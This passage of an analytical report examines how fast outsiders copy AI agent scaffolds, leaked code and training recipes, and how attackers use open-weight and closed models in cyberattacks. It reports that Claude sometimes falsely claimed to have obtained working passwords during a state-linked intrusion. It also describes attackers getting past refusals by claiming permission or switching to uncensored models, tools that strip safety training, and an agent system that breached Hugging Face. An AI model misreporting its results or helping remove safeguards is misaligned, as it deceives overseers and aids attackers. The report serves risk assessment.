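For Vicuna this gives (638 − 513) ÷ (693 − 513), or about 69%, but the figure is rough because the totals shift. LMSYS called the evaluation "non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it came from an older Mistral model. An employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked it. The file was already compressed for ordinary computers, so people could run it immediately without further packaging. But compression discards some of the precision that further training normally relies on, so miqu was a worse starting point for fine-tuning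 than the LLaMA weights had been.

### Published training recipes

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Three projects soon became known as reproductions, although each copied something different.

TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley, appeared within a week of R1's release. It copied R1's method on a small scale, using reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to search for solutions and check them, but only in narrow tasks such as the number game Countdown. The model came nowhere near R1's general ability. The s1 project fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model, which gave it some of the behaviour of a reasoning model without reproducing DeepSeek's training. Open-R1 was a Hugging Face project to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek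 had not released, and that work was only beginning when the project was announced.

One of the three projects was a demonstration, one was a shortcut and one was a plan, so recording them all as copies of R1 "within weeks" would be misleading. The small demonstrations show that outsiders could understand and run the recipe almost immediately. But both finished projects used Qwen models, so they give little assurance that the recipes would work on a different base model.

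### Copied scaffolds

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Two days later, Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) described an open version built in what the team called a "24h+" sprint. In the companies' own tests on GAIA's research questions, Deep Research averaged 67.36% on single attempts (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025) and Hugging Face's agent scored 55.15%.

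The copy reached 82% of the original's score, but the Hugging Face team took its text-based web browser and file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent that already scored around 46%. On the measure used above for Vicuna, the sprint closed about 43% of the gap between Magentic-One and Deep Research.

OpenAI's results also list an earlier system at 63.64%, the best score on the public leaderboard before Deep Research came out. Hugging Face's agent scored 8 points below that, so the sprint did not improve on the best earlier performance, but it gave the public a free, readable scaffold that did better than the previous open one.

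Most of the improvement came from having the agent write its actions as short programs, a technique researchers had published in 2024. When the team made the same agent write its actions in JSON, a structured data format, the score fell to 33%. Copying was fast partly because this technique and Microsoft's tools were already available, and Hugging Face only needed to combine them.

The sprint also copied only the kind of software that surrounds OpenAI's model. It did not reproduce the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used to train a version of o3 on browsing and reasoning tasks. The project's leader, Aymeric Roucher, said that the agent "worked well" with o1, Futurism reports. Since o1 is a closed OpenAI model, the 55.15% does not show how well the scaffold would work with open-weight models. Hugging Face listed tests with open models such as R1 among its next steps.

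*DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), presents an open recipe for training agents that write long research reports. It came out 289 days after Deep Research, while the scaffold took two days. Part of the longer delay probably reflects when the institute chose to start, so it doesn't measure how difficult the training was to copy. Still, the difference fits the earlier experiments, in which training took more data and hardware than the software around the model did.

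The fastest copying on record required no reconstruction because the source code itself leaked. On 31 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic had exposed the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic had included a debugging file in a public software package, and the file allowed anyone to recover about 512,000 lines of the code. In a press statement quoted by TechSpot (2026), Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release.

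An intern at another company announced the discovery at 4:23 a.m. New York time, and copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to VentureBeat (2026). *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic had the original removed. It dates the faulty package to 30 March, but time zones may explain the difference.

The number of copies on GitHub doesn't show how many people used the leak to read and change Claude Code's inner workings, or whether any open-weight model scored higher as a result. People could already use Claude Code as a finished product before the leak, and Palisade Research had entered it in a hacking contest a year earlier.

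Tencent's work with GLM-5.2 is better evidence on that point because it includes a score. Tencent published its CyberGym result by the end of July, at most 45 days after the model's release. But Tencent owned the scaffold and had already used it with GLM-5.1, while an outsider would first have had to obtain or rebuild it.

### Time to discovery

These delays don't include the time it takes someone to find an enhancement. Evidence on that time comes from tests in which a later team got much better performance from the same model than an earlier team had.

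In April 2024, Meta published a set of hacking tests on which models succeeded 5% of the time with one kind of memory error and 24% with a more advanced kind. By June, Google's Project Zero had raised these rates to 100% and 76% by changing the agent software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other cases in which outsiders used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability than pre-release testing had found.

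Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, has the best-documented case. It used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, the high-school contest that also supplied Wei and colleagues' tasks. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compare their result with earlier ones:

| Published | Team | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
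| 2023 | InterCode's creators | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| December 2024 | Palisade Research | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The scores are not strictly comparable because the teams used different models and excluded different tasks. Palisade excluded 15, most of them because they needed internet resources that no longer worked. Even if its agent had failed all 15, it would have solved 81 of 100, still more than EnIGMA's 72.

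Comparing scaffolds on the same model is more informative. In a scaffold like the original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt per task and 43 with ten. In Palisade's best scaffold it solved 79 with five attempts, so retries can't account for most of the gain.

The changes were simple. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result, so Palisade showed it the full history and more of each result. Palisade also installed programs the model had been trying to use, required commands in a fixed format, and raised the limit from 10 commands per attempt to 30. It had the model write down its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. A more elaborate method, which explored several lines of attack at once, did no better.

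Memorised answers may have raised the score. The agent sometimes guessed the answer to a different puzzle, which suggests that some solutions were in its training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those may simply have been easy. The researchers couldn't settle the question, but they believe the improvement was real. Memorisation would also have helped the same model in the weaker scaffold.

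On the public record, the discovery took five weeks, four months or 21 months, depending on where the count begins. The team worked for five weeks, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The prompting technique that helped most had been public since March 2023 at the latest, before the benchmark existed. Much of the calendar time passed without anyone publishing a serious attempt, so discovery time depends on how many people are looking as well as on how hard the technique is to find.

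Palisade then tried getting more people to look for ways to improve AI agents' performance. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking contests in March 2025 that were open to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. For the first, they chose 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half, based on their own earlier agent. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

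A start-up spent about 500 hours designing one of the four. One person made another in 17 hours, spent mostly on adjusting prompts for existing scaffolds, and a third was Claude Code with instructions for solving such puzzles. Several methods therefore reached the same score, some with very little work, and one organisation's best effort had found none of them.

The second contest was much harder for the agents. About two-thirds of its 62 puzzles required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 puzzles a week earlier, solved 5 of the 62, while the start-up's agent solved 20. An enhancement found quickly for one kind of task may need more work before it helps with another.

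### From a working copy to something anyone can run

A copied enhancement can work for its developers but be unusable for others. A GAIA score for Hugging Face's open research agent was available two days after Deep Research came out, but a dependable public version was not. Visitors to the public demo reported waiting up to an hour for a turn, after which it crashed. In one case, the agent had sent the model 419,624 tokens when the limit was 128,000. People who tried to install the agent on their own machines complained of errors and missing instructions.

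Removing refusals, which mattered a lot in the biology tests of gpt-oss, has the longest packaging time in the table. By June 2024 researchers had published a way to do this by editing the weights, but applying it still took some understanding of how the models work internally. A tool that did this with a single command didn't appear until November 2025.

The security firm 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safety training removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). The average number published rose from about 89 a month before the tool came out to about 338 a month afterwards, and the number of accounts producing such models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

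The tool accounts for much of the increase but probably not all of it. In early 2026, 54% of new originals were made with it. If that share held for the whole period, about 183 of the 338 came from the tool and 155 from other methods, and 155 is still well above the earlier average. Some producers don't state their method, so the tool's true share may be higher.

Other people then repackage these models. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies suited to ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per original, and three accounts had made just over half of them. About 1,800 were copies of one producer's 192 originals, and many other originals may have had none.

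The supply of these models and their use haven't risen together. New GitHub programs that rely on them began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the one-command tool existed. 10a Labs links that growth to Ollama, a separate service that lets users download and start a model with one command. Developers apparently cared more about installing a few existing models easily than about having more models to choose from.

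An older study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identifies 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, and finds that the number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The March 2025 figure is almost ten times 10a Labs' monthly average of originals for the period. The two studies define and detect the models differently, and the older one doesn't appear to separate originals from copies. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results without checking a sample by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

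Neither count measures capability. Many entries are duplicates, and 41% of those in 10a Labs' collection are based on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop. Thousands of modified small models are strong evidence that a technique that needs few resources spreads once someone packages it for others to use. They are much weaker evidence about the largest open-weight models, which fewer people can run, let alone modify.

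### Why the record is unreliable

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Teams rarely publish failed attempts to copy a technique, and nobody records the techniques that no one tried to copy.

Suppose developers publish 20 enhancements in a year. Outsiders copy six of them, after 2, 3, 5, 9, 20 and 40 days. They try and fail to copy eight more, and ignore the remaining six (all invented figures). The median delay among the successes is 7 days. But the figure an assessor needs is

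chance of a copy within *t* days = enhancements copied within *t* days ÷ all enhancements published

For 30 days, this is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The published record includes the successful copies but not the total, so it can show that copying within two days is possible, but not how often it happens.

The sample is also biased toward famous products. Deep Research and Claude Code came from leading companies, so thousands of developers had a reason to examine them on the first day. A useful prompt in the appendix of an obscure paper may not be copied for years. Palisade's main improvement came from a similarly neglected combination of known techniques.

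Announcements also tend to overstate results. Vicuna's title included the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk leading to the warning about the evaluation. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that an open reproduction "will take time", but Futurism still presented the result as a sign of how replaceable OpenAI's tools had become. Some announced copies are fake. According to Trend Micro, within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak, criminals had set up fake GitHub pages that offered the leaked code but delivered password-stealing software. Counting repositories by name would have included these pages.

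Private work produces the opposite error, because leaving it out of the public record makes enhancement look slower and weaker than it is. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools to its first contest. None took part, and most never replied. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies don't need to show their results in public because they serve particular customers or prove themselves in other ways. One start-up came forward uninvited, and its agent took first place among the AI entrants in both contests.

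Criminals and intelligence agencies have even less reason to publish. Private groups never release their enhancements, but they can use one the day they find it because they don't need anyone else to copy or package their work. Contests with prizes reveal some of this hidden ability at low cost, but only from people willing to be seen.

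## What attackers and legitimate users have been seen to do

Tenzai, an Israeli start-up that builds private AI hacking agents, made its results public in 2026. It finished first in the third-quarter rankings of HackerOne, a platform where organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the targets were the live networks of government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. According to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*, Tenzai said it had used GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published two weeks before the quarter began.

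Pavel Gurvich, Tenzai's chief executive, said the team relied only on GLM for the whole quarter, according to Yam News' *中國開源模型奪駭客競賽冠軍* (2026). The Taiwanese article gives the company's name as Tenable, which is a different security firm.

### How much of the win came from the model

Tenzai had a strong agent before GLM-5.2 existed. In a press release online by April 2026, Tenzai claimed its agent had placed in the top 1% on six hacking-puzzle platforms. The win therefore shows what GLM-5.2 can do inside software Tenzai had already developed, which most people who download the model don't have.

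To separate the model's contribution from the software's, a researcher would have to run several models in the same software, then one model in several kinds of software. A Security, another Israeli firm, has done the first with its own private system of four agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the firm planted 14 flaws in newly built web applications and gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate, with three runs per model.

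The best three models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which found 13 of the 14 flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash, which each found 12 per run. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads and of some other parts of the system.

So a firm with good software can apparently replace a closed model with an open-weight one and lose little. But A Security's test doesn't show how the models would have done without its software.

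Developers disagree about how much the software still matters. In July, PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, summarised one team's account of building a bug-hunting agent. The team spent most of its effort keeping the agent logged in, choosing targets and checking its findings. The summary also covers a test in which Strix, a public agent tool, ran for almost 12 hours and missed a flaw that had not yet been published.

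Three weeks later, PentesterLab described the opposite trend at Winfunc, which had used open models to find six flaws in the web server NGINX. Winfunc was removing detailed instructions from its software because newer models could do more of the reasoning themselves. It kept the parts that assign jobs, discard duplicates and check findings. Both teams still rely on software to check findings.

A HackerOne ranking is also a poor measure of capability. It depends on who else competed, how many targets a team tried and how much it spent. An agent from the start-up XBOW topped HackerOne's American leaderboard in 2025, a year before GLM-5.2 came out, so a high ranking didn't require that model. Participants have the owners' permission to look for flaws, whereas a real intruder may lose access after setting off one alert.

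Tenzai's result doesn't belong in the credited figure C* either, because C* covers only public enhancements. But it shows that a well-equipped private group can get valuable work out of a downloaded model within months of its release. Such a group's capabilities may be well ahead of anything the public can assemble.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Hugging Face used the same model, GLM-5.2, for defence after an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its network in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack records to closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers.

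Agents built on GLM-5.2 analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It published the account 30 days after the release of GLM-5.2, so a skilled team can put a new open-weight model to serious use within a month.

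Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it would not refuse the work and because the stolen credentials would stay on the company's own machines. The company did not describe any fine-tuning or report comparing the model's analysis with a closed model's. The case therefore shows only that GLM-5.2 was good enough at reading logs, which is a different skill from breaking into a network.

The advantage over closed models may not last. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later let Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for cyber defence. Smaller organisations without that access, or without the hardware to run a large model, have fewer options.

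### Which models attackers use

Most of the evidence about attackers comes from technology companies, security firms and national agencies, which describe cases they happen to have investigated. Their reports can show that a practice exists, but not what share of attackers run open-weight models.

The reports describe many cases of attackers using closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work and a few of the intrusions succeeded, but it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that another espionage group with links to China used Claude, Gemini or Codex in 2026 to write attack programs and fix errors.

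Attackers don't always choose the most capable model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes Android malware that sent information about the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The model only had to work out where to tap, so a stronger one might have cost more without much benefit.

Attackers who can get what they want from a closed, hosted model have little reason to run their own, and the safeguards on closed models often don't stop them. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from the security company Cisco Talos, examines records that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. Most of the time, attackers got past a refusal by claiming to have permission. In one case, an attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which did the task.

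Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts consider the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. An attacker can avoid the subscription fee by downloading an open-weight model, but running a large one still takes expensive hardware. Using a stolen account avoids both costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

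Even a product that criminals advertise as a private model may depend on other companies' closed models. The seller of Xanthorox, an AI hacking service, claimed to have built its own model. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the service relied on commercial models and open-source software. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* identifies Gemini as one of those models.

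### Which enhancements attackers add

Attackers have added public agent tools to AI models. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected Chinese group had used two such tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One was Strix, which missed the unpublished flaw in the test above. The other, Hexstrike, worked with a memory system that tracked what the agent had learned about the target.

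Google also saw attackers experiment with an add-on for Claude Code that contains information about more than 85,000 past security flaws. The add-on works without access to the weights and gives the model examples to consult, much as the biology abstracts did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

By November, attackers were using or testing several systems that coordinate specialised agents, including CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. In September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google described a system that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement, and linked it to activity against French websites. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were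 unlikely before 2027. The French case doesn't necessarily contradict that judgement, which concerned advanced attacks automated from start to finish.

None of these enhancements requires training a model. This fits the earlier experiments, in which scaffolds were easier to copy than training was. Attackers who want a model without refusals can also download one that someone else has modified. Anthropic found altered copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its own tests, according to the Bulgarian article *Нов китайски AI модел показва опасен потенциал за откриване на слабости*. Those copies don't show who uses them or for what.

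The user's skill still affects the result. Biasini and his colleagues found that novices could build working malicious programs, but these did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Skilled attackers built far more sophisticated programs. A Lawfare article published shortly after the release of Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 Code similarly concluded that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't carry out a whole campaign on request. Tenzai's win and the November report are reasons to revisit that conclusion, although neither shows a novice running a campaign with an open-weight model.

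Infosecurity Magazine reports that extortion groups stole AI models, prompts and source code from companies in North America and Europe in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. The victims included healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Two cases from 2025 often come up in discussions of open-weight models and malware, but neither shows an attacker running such a model on private hardware.

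In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that it named LameHug and tentatively linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model then about eight months old, to turn written instructions into computer commands. This task was much simpler than the puzzles in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which also used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

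LameHug accessed Qwen through a Hugging Face online service, so a provider could have cut the attackers off, as with a closed model.

PromptLock, which at first looked more like the case that assessors worry about, was a research prototype that no criminal group had used in an attack. It was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files for payment, and it used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the program, then corrected its account after researchers at New York University identified it as their own.

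ESET announced PromptLock three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, so PromptLock is better evidence of how quickly a university team can build a prototype than of what criminals do. ESET's mistake also shows how hard it can be to tell research from crime when investigators have only a program to examine.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested more directly whether a capable model makes its user more capable, by measuring what people achieved in a laboratory.

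A trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set of tasks representing the main steps of a complex biological procedure. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

Models of the time, such as OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, did well on some written biology tests, but a person in a laboratory also has to handle materials, notice mistakes and decide which advice to follow. A high C* on written questions may therefore greatly overstate what a novice can do with the model.

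However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Because so few people finished, a standard calculation gives a 95% range for the difference from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in four.

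The secondary results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

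The result is also limited to novices using mid-2025 models. Experts might have gained more, because they can recognise bad advice, and newer models might help either group more. An assessor can't apply the result directly to hacking either, because an agent can carry out the steps of a hack itself, while a person still had to do the physical work in the laboratory.

### Why few known cases are weak evidence

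A small number of known attacks with enhanced open-weight models might mean that attackers seldom use them, or that investigators seldom recognise them.

The Hugging Face breach shows how difficult it can be to identify the model behind an attack. The company had a detailed log of the intruder's actions, but on 16 July it didn't know whether the agents ran on a closed model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) linked the breach to an evaluation of its own models. If the agents had run on a downloaded model, no provider would have had records connecting them to the attack.

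Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. Its analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped write the criminals' program, because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but they did not identify which one it was.

The way investigators collect evidence also makes them more likely to find misuse of hosted models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse of their own services. Biasini and his colleagues worked from records left by tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The security blog SnailSploit describes another search, in which SentinelLabs found more than 7,000 files containing keys for AI providers. This kind of search would miss a program that runs a model on the attacker's own computer, because such a program doesn't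 need a key.

Suppose that 100 attackers use hosted models and another 100 run open-weight models privately. Investigators identify the model in 30% of the hosted cases but only 2% of the private ones (all invented figures). They will then know of 30 attackers with hosted models and 2 with private ones. Open-weight models will appear to account for 6% of cases when the true share is half. In general,

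apparent share = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × h)

where *s* is the true share of attackers who run models privately, *p* is the chance of identifying a private model and *h* is the chance of identifying a hosted one. Nobody knows *p*, so an assessor can't work backwards from the known cases to the true share.

The public record is also incomplete because victims may keep a breach quiet and investigators may withhold details while a case is open. Companies also have commercial reasons to publicise some cases. Google sells security services as well as AI, and Tenzai sells the kind of testing that alarming results make more attractive. These interests affect which findings become public, though they don't make the findings false.

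Many of the incidents in Google's September 2026 report date from April to June, when GLM-5.2 was at most two weeks old and GLM-5.3 was not yet public. An attacker who started adapting either model on the day it was released might not appear in a public report until months later. The incident record is therefore better evidence about the open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 than about the ones people can download now.

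The lack of evidence is still somewhat informative, because investigators can see an attack's effects even if they can't identify the model used. If many groups had made open-weight models able to break into systems reliably and at an expert level, defenders should notice more successful attacks, or new kinds of attack. In November, John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times. That is some evidence against widespread use of new attack methods, but much weaker evidence that few groups are using downloaded models to speed up old ones.
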